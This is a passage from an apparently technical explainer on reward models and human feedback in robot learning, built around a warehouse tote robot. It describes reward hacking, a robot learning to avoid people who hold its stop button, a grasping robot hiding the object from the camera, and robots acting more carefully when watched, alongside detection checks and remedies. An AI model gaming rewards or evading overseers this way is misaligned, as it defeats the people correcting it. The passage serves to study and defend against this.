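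The training labels came from the order of the pictures in successful videos, so nobody had to score progress by hand. Each label is the number of frames between two pictures, divided by the number of frames left after the first. In a video of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames and counts as +50%. Going back from frame 60 to frame 20 counts as −40/40, or −100%. A robot should therefore lose points each time it puts a tote back and grips it again, which gives some protection against the loops in the previous section if the network's estimates are accurate. If the network gave +50% for the grip and only −40% for putting the tote back, the robot would gain reward with every repetition.

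For the "done" output, Zhai and colleagues labelled the first 80% of each video as unfinished and the last 5% as finished. They left out the part in between because the moment of completion is hard to identify. They also paired some videos with the wrong instruction and set the progress to zero, so that the model would learn to use the text. They trained the model on more than 3,000 hours of video of people and about 1,200 hours of robot data.

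Time is an imperfect measure of progress on a shared floor. If a tote robot backs out of an aisle to let a worker through, the images look like a demonstration played in reverse, and the reward may well be negative. To avoid this, developers would have to include training videos of robots giving way and label that behavior as part of the job.

On four real tasks, such as unfolding a mat and scooping rice, robots trained with VLAC's rewards raised their success rate from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Without human help during training, their final success rate averaged 88% over ten trials per task. The robots had first learned from nearly 100 demonstrations. Zhai and colleagues compared different kinds of human help but not different sources of reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the robots would have done with human labels.

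VLAC was also tested on videos of failed attempts, by measuring how closely its progress estimates followed chronological order, where 1 is a perfect match. After the model had seen one example of the task, the result was 0.89 on successful videos and 0.44 on failed ones. VLAC's scores therefore separate success from failure, but a failed attempt can still collect positive rewards along the way.

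### Why rare success makes a scorer unreliable

Suppose a reward model passes 90% of the tote robot's successful deliveries and wrongly passes 10% of its failures. How far the company can trust a pass depends on how often the robot succeeds:

| In 1,000 attempts | Robot succeeds 20% of the time | Robot succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that pass | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that pass | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
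| Share of passes that are real | 69% | 32% |

The reward model is equally accurate in both cases. But when the robot rarely succeeds, there are so many failures that even the small share the model passes by mistake outnumbers the real successes. A training method that copies every attempt with a pass would copy about two failures for each success.

Whether this ruins training depends on the kind of error. If the false passes are random, a robot with success rate p has a pass rate of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. The pass rate still rises with p, so the policy with the highest success rate also has the highest pass rate. Training only gets slower, because the signal is weaker. A robot that doubles its success rate from 5% to 10% raises its pass rate only from 14% to 18%.

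Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the only failures that pass are deliveries of the wrong tote, and all of them pass. A robot that always brought the wrong tote would have a pass rate of 100%, while one that always brought the right tote would have 90%, so training would favour the first robot. Earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted is called *reward hacking*, and it doesn't require an intention to cheat.

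Both problems are a good reason to teach a robot the basic skill from demonstrations first and to have people label the early attempts. But a higher success rate only helps with random errors, and the robot can still exploit a systematic error at any success rate.

### What kinds of errors reward models make

Lee and colleagues show three scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the gripper slipped past the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the score was 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and received a 2. In the third, the toy monkey was still hanging above the towel when the video ended, but the score was 5. When the researchers asked for a description of the first video, the model's answer correctly listed the objects on the table but included a firm grasp and a pull that the video doesn't show. Lee and colleagues say that errors like these also help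 explain the gap between their own model and human labels. *Demo2Reward* (2026) also reports false passes.

The wording of the instruction can also affect the score. *RoboRMBench* (2026) reports contradictory scores for reworded instructions. If "take the blue tote to station 4" and "bring station 4 the blue tote" lead to different scores for the same video, part of the reward depends on phrasing rather than on the robot's work. An engineer can easily test for this by scoring a few hundred stored videos with several wordings of the instruction.

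To find out which errors robots exploit, researchers have to train robots on the scores. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) did this on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots started with random movements, had no demonstrations, and received rewards only from the reward model. The researchers then compared *perceived success*, the highest progress the reward model reported, with *true success*, measured independently.

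When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini scored the work, most failures combined high perceived success with low true success, because the robots had found behaviour that raised the score without solving the task. Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, writes a short account of what has changed in the video before it gives a progress score. When robots failed to learn from SOLE-R1, perceived success was more often low too, because the scores were too flat or noisy to guide them. This kind of failure is preferable because an engineer who sees a low score knows that something is wrong.

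With SOLE-R1, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Specialised models that score videos without written reasoning, including RoboReward and VLAC, led to almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. In the experiments above that had good results, the robots started from demonstrations. False passes do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they are for a robot that moves at random.

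When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, reward hacking increased substantially because the model gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. Together with Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that realistic failures are among the most valuable training data for a reward model. A company that deletes videos of failed deliveries loses data it would need to build a better one.

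### When success and the wrong drawer rise together

In these examples, a low success rate eventually reveals the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that is harder to notice, in which a flawed reward makes the robot better in some ways and worse in others. The researchers told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper one more than 20 millimetres further out.

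The robot first learned from demonstrations. It then opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong drawer in 14.1%. From this starting point, Luo and colleagues trained it with several rewards, using 5,040 attempts for each training run. The main one was Robometer, a 2026 reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video. These are the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per trained policy:

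| Reward | Right drawer opened | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer made the robot better at its task, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in about a quarter of attempts. A manager who looked only at the success rate would have missed this. Training with the true completion signal improved success at least as much, with almost no increase in wrong-object failures, so the learned reward caused the problem. The same problem appeared in all five training runs with Robometer and in three more on a second machine.

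The researchers also tried the procedure that Robometer's developers recommend, which combines a penalty for each step with estimated progress and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points and success by only 5.7. In a related set of 4,464 attempts, the 0.6 threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It would have accepted the failures after 236 steps on average, compared with 295 for successes, so the robot would have received a smaller total step penalty for opening the wrong drawer than for opening the right one.

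Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true signal. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points).

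For the tote robot, the equivalent would be delivering the neighbouring tote. This may be worse than delivering nothing, because a missing tote is obvious, but items from the wrong one may end up in a customer's parcel.

### How high accuracy hid the error

Engineers would normally test Robometer before using it, and it would have passed. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. On the robot's attempts before reinforcement learning, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

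The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. In most of the other failures the robot achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise, and the AUROC between them and the successes was .914. Between successes and wrong-object failures it was only .539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

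Wrong-object failures hardly affected the overall AUROC because they made up only 17% of all failures. Even if every one of them had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

Luo and colleagues found the cause by rescoring stored videos with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. But with the instruction to open the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening scored higher (.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (.60). Robometer's scores depend on whether a drawer opens, but not reliably on which drawer the instruction names.

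RoboReward has the same weakness, although Lee and colleagues changed instructions during training so that the model's scores would depend on them. Under their labelling rules, a wrong object is a major error and should score 3, not 4. In Luo and colleagues' test, wrong-object failures averaged 4.8 out of 5, the same as successes. Swapping instructions evidently isn't enough if too few of the swaps involve the same action on another object in view, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

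Lee and colleagues concluded from simulations that more accurate reward models produce better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured the success rate, which a more accurate model can raise even as a particular kind of failure increases.

### Why training makes both outcomes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that rewards high scores but also penalises moving too far from the original policy:

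new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

This has the same form as the update rule in Wang and colleagues' system, with β in place of λ, so a smaller β allows bigger changes. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 100%. Here is an example with invented scores and a β of 0.5:

| Outcome | Old frequency | Reward | exp(reward / β) | New frequency |
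|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 37.6% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 25.5% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 36.8% |

The right drawer has the highest reward, but training also makes the wrong drawer much more common. The other failures, which score far lower, become rarer. When training changes the policy only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average for all attempts, and the wrong drawer's 0.75 is above the average of 0.40. In the experiment, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

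With these scores, training harder doesn't solve the problem quickly. If β is 0.1, the other failures almost disappear, but the robot opens the wrong drawer 31% of the time. The reward for the right drawer is only slightly higher, so β would have to be much smaller for that difference to determine which drawer the robot opens.

If the wrong drawer scores slightly higher than the right one, training harder eventually lowers the success rate. With the two rewards swapped, success rises to 44% at a β of 0.1, but at a β of 0.02 it falls to 10% and the robot mostly chooses the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a simpler policy that only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. At least in this case, the falling success rate makes the problem visible.

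The formula also correctly predicted the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a similar cube beside it. The robot chose a cube mainly by position, and Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the wrong cube was in the second position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the two others they tested.

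The same reward model can be harmful or helpful depending on where the objects are. A warehouse that tests a reward model with one rack layout can't assume the result holds after it rearranges the racks.

### A check to run before training

Because the formula needs only the robot's behaviour before reinforcement learning, engineers can apply it without training anything:

1. Run the current policy once on a set of test attempts.
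2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Step 4 requires judgement about which attempts to compare with. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other outcome, so the comparison should be with the average of all attempts. In the stacking task, the robot picked a cube mainly by its position. A stronger preference for the wrong cube's position would therefore turn correct stacks into wrong ones, so the comparison should be with successes alone.

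Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, while one training run used 5,040. A person can label 512 videos by hand in a day. The check was right in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. On videos of the real arm before reinforcement learning, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .34 for successes and .10 overall. The check would therefore have given a warning on the real robot too.

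The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer task with Robometer, the formula predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the researchers measured an increase of 10.2 over eight runs. The check can only estimate how training will change the frequency of behaviour the robot already shows, but training can also create new behaviour. If the robot never takes the wrong tote in the first 200 attempts but starts to later, the check will miss it. It will also miss failures that the engineers didn't anticipate and so didn't label. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check during training and to watch some of the highest-scoring videos for unlisted failures.

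### Repairing the reward

If the check gives a warning, training in smaller steps will only delay wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues found that these failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also tried subtracting the score for the wrong instruction ("open the top drawer") from the score for the right one, but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

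The successful fix removed the visual evidence that had led the reward model to score the wrong drawer highly. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position and leaves the robot and the named object in place. It then renders the video frames again and passes them to the same reward model. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27, while successes scored almost the same as before.

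Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong stacks remained. On the real arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate. Rendering the frames a second time without moving the objects back didn't help, which confirms that the reset caused the improvement.

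Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, reduced the robot's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre in 85 of the original 88 successes, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly all of them. A rule against side effects can prevent a robot from learning a task if the rule doesn't allow for harmless contact.

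The repair needs a simulator that can restore and move every object, so it doesn't work for robots that learn from real deliveries. Those robots could instead use a sensor or a small model trained on labelled outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained such a model, a *verifier*, on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task. In a separate experiment with a different starting policy, training on the verifier's scores raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. In a warehouse, a barcode reader could do the same job with less effort because it identifies the tote directly. The reward model could still score progress, with the final reward given only if the barcode matches.

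Most of this evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. Re-rendering can also hide damage to other people's goods. Suppose the tote robot knocks a neighbouring tote off the rack while taking the right one. The program puts the fallen tote back before the reward model scores the video, so the robot gets a full score. Putting objects back stops the robot from earning a reward for moving the wrong one, but any damage would need a separate penalty.

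## Learning from the feedback of individual people

Video-scoring models judge whether a robot did its task. The people on the floor are better placed to judge whether it drove too close to someone or blocked a rack that a picker needed. They can give the robot four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What it tells the learner | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| A score, such as +1 for waiting in the aisle | How good one person found a piece of behaviour | As a reward to predict and maximise, or as an advantage |
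| A choice between two attempts | Which one is better, but not whether either is acceptable | Engineers fit a reward model to many such choices |
| An intervention | What to do instead | The policy copies the correction or learns from its outcome |
| A stop | Something went wrong or was about to | The attempt ends with a penalty, or someone reviews the recording |

### Scores as rewards and scores as advantages

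*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person's scores replace the ordinary reward. The system learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score the person would give for action a in state s, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted score. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer considers the consequences of an action before scoring it. The trainer doesn't need to know how to steer the robot or explain what it did wrong, so almost any worker can give this feedback.

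Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the robot improved, but they didn't test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and participants scored its first step from −50 to 50:

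| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step if it was an improvement and scolded the dog otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a person's score resembles an advantage rather than a reward, because it depends on how the robot usually behaves. Their method, COACH, therefore puts the score f where a standard algorithm would use the advantage:

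change in parameters = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and α sets the step size. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

The difference matters when people praise work less because they have come to expect it. Suppose a picker at first gives the tote robot +4 for waiting until she has finished, and +1 the one time it squeezes past her slowly instead of at full speed. A month later she takes the waiting for granted and gives it only +0.5. Under TAMER, the predicted score for waiting drifts down from 4 towards 0.5, and once it falls below 1, the robot starts squeezing past her. Under COACH, the +0.5 still makes waiting slightly more likely because it is positive.

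If the trainer stops scoring the robot, neither method changes its behaviour. TAMER skips the update when there is no score, because the trainer may have stopped watching. But if an engineer records the missing scores as rewards of 0 and uses a standard algorithm, the robot will gradually stop doing what the trainer wanted it to keep doing.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many rewards in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, and taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, which lowered the predicted score for staying, and the robot drove forward. The researchers designed the scenario to expose the problem, and one of them was the trainer, so the test doesn't show how often this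 would happen in a workplace. The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it learned only three of them and failed at the two that built on earlier lessons.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy if the person's scores equal the true advantage, but people's scores only approximate it. An action the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave an average of −18.3 to a dog that repeated its usual route. They may have been punishing it for not improving. Such punishment is useful if a better route exists, but it could drive a robot away from behaviour that is already optimal. COACH also relies on the trainer knowing what the robot normally does, which a worker returning from a month's leave may not know.

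Later versions extended both methods to larger neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) adapted TAMER to complex inputs such as images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did something similar for COACH. Trainers' reaction times can vary considerably. The TurtleBot experiments assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds between an action and its score, while the 2019 system worked best with a delay of just over a second. A robot driving at one metre per second travels about a metre in that time, so with the wrong delay setting, a trainer's complaint about a near miss could count against what the robot did after moving away.

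### Choosing between two attempts

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give each a number. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each attempt has a hidden reward r and that the person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a video in which the tote robot waits for a worker and 0.5 to one in which it squeezes past. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first video is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or 73%. If the person chooses the first video, training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If they choose the second, training moves the rewards closer together. A difference of 2 between the rewards would mean a probability of 88%, and a difference of 3 would mean 95%.

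The probability that a person will choose one video over another depends only on the difference between the two videos' rewards. Adding ten to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who finds both videos alarming can't express this by choosing one. A "neither is acceptable" button would let them report it, but engineers would have to process those answers separately.

Choices can also reduce the effect of a person's changing standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who had each spent five or ten minutes scoring software agents in three simulated games. The same person often gave very different scores to almost identical behaviour at different times. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore compared scores only within windows of ten consecutive moments, or five seconds, when the person's standards had probably stayed the same. Each window gives 45 pairs, and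 a pair counted as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range.

A reward model trained on these pairs could continue to guide the agents after the person had left. For the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this model worked better in all three games than one that predicted the raw scores. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game, so the conversion doesn't correct for careless scoring. The games also had a clear objective, whereas scores on a warehouse floor would also reflect what each worker wants from the robot.

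### Taking over the controls

An intervention gives the robot more information than a score because it includes an example of what to do instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL around this idea at the University of California, Berkeley. Training a new task takes four steps:

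1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers use them to train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from.
4. The learning program updates the policy during practice. Half of each training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from a store of everything that happened during practice.

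The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. For comparison, the researchers trained robots to imitate people, on most tasks with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. They tested each policy 100 times:

| Task | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time with imitation | Time with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
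| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Training took one to two and a half hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took six. A run of 100 successes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean three or four failures an hour at 120 attempts an hour.

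The corrections were essential for some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with more demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement so quick that correcting it by hand is impractical. All the tasks were done at fixed stations, and the reward did not account for people nearby.

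Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions in which the operator finishes the job, because these make the value function too optimistic. Suppose the tote robot succeeds in 30% of attempts after an off-centre grip, and a supervisor rescues half of the attempts that would have failed. The recorded success rate is 30% + 35% = 65%, so the value function greatly underestimates the harm of an off-centre grip. On a night shift without a supervisor, the success rate is only 30%. It is better for the supervisor to fix the grip and immediately hand back control, so the robot has to complete the delivery itself.

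Newer systems apply human corrections to VLAs. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several, including HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a VLA away from unsatisfactory movements. It argues that such methods don't account enough for changes in the camera images. *ReF-HIL* (2026) bases its value estimates on the actions people choose, and compares the resulting method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks.

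### When a correction is a bad example

RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, labels every human correction "Advantage: positive", whatever the value function predicts. This makes sense because corrections often happen in unusual situations, where the value function has little data and might label a careful correction as a mistake. The policy would then learn to avoid the movement the expert was trying to teach. Amin and colleagues found the rule useful and say it is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the robot and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

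The assumption fails if the person at the controls is in a hurry. Suppose the tote robot meets a worker in the aisle 900 times while driving itself. It waits 810 times and squeezes past 90 times, and 30% of the waits and 40% of the squeezes get a positive label. The training data then has 243 positive examples of waiting and 36 of squeezing past, so a policy conditioned on the positive label squeezes past 13% of the time. Now suppose an impatient supervisor takes over in another 100 encounters and steers past the worker each time. All 100 count as positive, so squeezing past now makes up 136 of the 379 positive examples, or 36%.

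A correction can also be right for a reason that the robot's cameras don't show. If a supervisor pulls the robot aside for a forklift approaching from behind, the recording may only show the robot pulling over in an empty aisle, and the policy learns to pull over in empty aisles.

HIL-SERL evaluates corrections by their outcomes, which protects it against clumsy ones. That wouldn't help the worker in the aisle, because squeezing past her still results in a successful delivery. A company could instead ask whoever takes control of the robot to record the reason, and have a second person check a sample of corrections before they receive a positive label.

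### What a stop teaches

A stop is the easiest feedback for a person to give, but it is the hardest to learn from because the person presses the button a moment after the problem begins and the robot gets no example of a better action. Engineers also have to decide how a stop affects the return. If the penalty is too low, the robot may learn to get itself stopped, just as it may learn to drop a tote when C_fail is low.

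Penalizing a robot whenever someone presses its stop button can teach it to avoid people who have the button. Suppose each stop costs 1,000 points and each step costs one. In the aisle beside the supervisor's desk, she stops the robot in 10% of attempts. Behind the racks it drives just as badly, but few people there have a button, and they stop it in only 2% of attempts. Driving behind the racks therefore saves an average of 80 points, so the robot would accept a detour of almost 80 steps, or eight seconds, to drive where people are less able to stop it.

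It is therefore safer to penalise the behaviour that led to the stop. A reviewer can use the time of the stop to find the problem in the recording, such as the robot passing within half a metre of someone at full speed. The penalty then applies whenever sensors detect that behaviour, whether or not anyone presses a button. If the supervisor stopped the robot because of a fire drill, engineers can leave the attempt out of the training data.

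### When workers disagree

Ana, Ben and Carla work near the tote robot. Each of them scores slow and fast driving from 1 to 5:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Workers who prefer it | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 |

Fast driving has the higher average score, and most of the workers prefer it. But a rule that protects the worst-off worker would select slow driving, because Carla's 2 for fast driving is the lowest score in the table.

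Carla can also change the result by exaggerating. If she reports 5 for slow and 1 for fast, the averages swap and slow driving wins by 3.67 to 3.33. Her exaggeration doesn't change the majority vote because she still has only one vote. Carla already got her way under the worst-off rule, but Ana could reverse that result by giving slow driving a 1. If Carla scores honestly, the lowest score is then 1 for slow and 2 for fast, so the robot speeds up.

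With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. But in the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when at least three options can win, any fixed voting rule that doesn't simply follow one person sometimes gives someone a reason to lie. Taking the median avoids this problem if the options lie along a scale and everyone prefers values closer to their own favourite. Suppose Ana wants the robot to drive at 1.5 metres per second, Ben at 1.2 and Carla at 0.6. If Carla claims to want 0, the median stays at 1.2, while the average falls from 1.1 to 0.9. A company that wants workers to set a speed could ask each of them for a number and take the median.

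Learning from pooled choices doesn't avoid these problems, because the Bradley-Terry model also acts as a voting rule. If people compare every pair equally often, it ranks the options by their total number of wins. Suppose three workers rank fast driving first, slow driving second and crawling last, while two rank slow first, crawling second and fast last. Fast beats slow by three votes to two. But if all five workers compare all three pairs, slow wins 7 comparisons, fast 6 and crawling 2. The reward model now ranks slow driving first, only because someone added videos of a crawling robot. The engineer who selects the videos can change which option ranks first even if every worker's preferences stay the same.

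Ji and Chen tested ways of combining people's judgments. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, had all 50 models vote on every pair, and used the share of votes as the training label. This worked better than using only the majority's choice. In the two more complex games, it also worked better than pooling everyone's data into one model, and agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with rewards that experts had designed. Pooling did well in the simplest game.

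It made sense to treat disagreement among the 50 people as error because they were all helping an agent pursue the same goal. But Carla's low score may be accurate, perhaps because she works in the aisle all day while Ana and Ben only meet the robot at the packing station. A majority vote is a sensible way to judge whether a tote arrived upright, but the lowest score deserves more weight in deciding how much risk or stress one person should bear for the convenience of others, even though workers can exaggerate their scores. Sometimes the robot can satisfy everyone, for example by driving slowly in Carla's aisle and fast everywhere else.

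### Learning norms first and trade-offs second

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. One person then chooses between pairs of attempts, and the system uses these choices to estimate how much weight each reward function should have.

Suppose attempt 1 scores 2 for delivering and 1 for giving way, while attempt 2 scores 1 and 3. With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are 1.5 and 2.0, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% probability that the person will choose attempt 2. With weights of 0.8 for delivering and 0.2 for giving way, the probability is only 40%. If the person chooses attempt 2, the equal weights become about one and a half times as credible as before, relative to the 0.8 and 0.2 weights. The system looks for pairs of attempts where the person's answer will rule out as many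 weights as possible, so it needs few questions.

In one simulated test of MORAL, an agent had 50 steps on a grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, with vases in the way. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. After a simulated person had made 25 choices, the agent's behaviour usually came close to the mix of goals that person wanted. In a simpler emergency test, the agent rescued an average of 5.76 out of 6 people and spent 40 steps fighting a fire. A method that learned only from choices needed 1,000 of them to rescue 5.62 people, and spent 12 steps on the fire. But the comparison favours MORAL, which also had demonstrations and a ready-made reward for firefighting.

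Peschl and colleagues also simulated a malicious person who always preferred the attempt with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided vases and no positive combination of their reward functions favours breaking them. This is a promising way to protect shared norms from a bad rater, but it only works if every reward in the combination supports the norm. When the researchers added a hand-written delivery reward that ignored vases, agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

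For the tote robot, experienced workers could demonstrate how to give way and keep passages clear, and a supervisor could then answer a couple of dozen questions about trade-offs. Peschl and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators and raters, so it is uncertain how well this would work with real people. The results became noticeably less accurate when just 10% of the answers were random. MORAL leaves the final trade-off to one person, so Ana, Ben and Carla would still have to agree on who answers the questions.

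### Robots that learn to look good

A robot trained on people's judgments is rewarded for what the rater sees. In a simulated grasping task OpenAI described in 2017, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A tote robot could learn to set down damaged totes with the crushed side facing away from the camera. It could also learn to drive more carefully when a supervisor is in view, because its own cameras show who is there.

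The clearest sign that a robot has learned to please its rater instead of doing better work is a gap between the ratings and something the rater doesn't control. This has probably happened if approval rises from 70% to 90% while packers still report damage in 8% of totes. Engineers can also film some attempts from a second angle, or compare how far the robot stays from workers with and without a supervisor nearby.

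*Blind rating* means that the rater doesn't know which version of the policy produced an attempt. Engineers mix videos of the old and new robots and remove the labels, so that nobody can favour the new one because they hope it is better. This can't remove every source of generosity, because the videos still show what the robot looks like. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to people's tendency to give too much positive feedback. Blind rating works better for choices between two videos than for COACH, which needs a rater who knows how the robot usually behaves.

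With *delayed rating*, people judge an attempt only once its consequences are known. For example, the packer who opens the tote can see a crushed corner that the camera missed. Delayed rating is too slow for methods that need a score within a second, but it works with RECAP, which collects hundreds of attempts before it updates the policy. The studies above didn't test either remedy against a robot that had learned to deceive its raters, so a company should keep some independent measurements even if it uses both.

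### Whom to ask

A company should ask everyone who works with or near the robot for feedback, including temporary staff and contractors, even if they have no authority over it. Supervisors know the job and often control the robot, but they may spend little time in its path, and their own targets may depend on its output. Pickers know whether it blocks their way, packers know what condition the totes arrive in, and cleaners may meet it when nobody else is around.

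In Ji and Chen's experiment, agents trained on the combined votes of all 50 people performed about as well as agents trained on those of the 15 people with the highest test scores. If that holds for workplace robots, they could learn from everyone's feedback, not just that of the people best at giving it, with little loss in performance.

A reward model trained on pooled ratings can also give too much weight to the people who submit the most. Suppose two supervisors submit 500 ratings a week between them, and 40 pickers submit 50 in total. The supervisors would then supply 91% of the data. Training one reward model per person and weighting the models equally would prevent this imbalance, but most pickers would have given only one or two ratings, far too few to train a model. The company would have to collect more ratings from the pickers, during paid time, or train one model for each group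 of people who do similar work.

Workers also need to be able to answer honestly. A picker on a temporary contract may hesitate to give a low rating to a robot that her manager is proud of, or to press stop when the whole team has a delivery target. Anonymous ratings make criticism safer but make it harder to notice when one person submits the same complaint 50 times. A system can address both problems by giving each worker a random code, limiting how often each code can be used to rate, and keeping the list that links codes to names away from their manager.

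## Rewarding individual robots and pooling their experience

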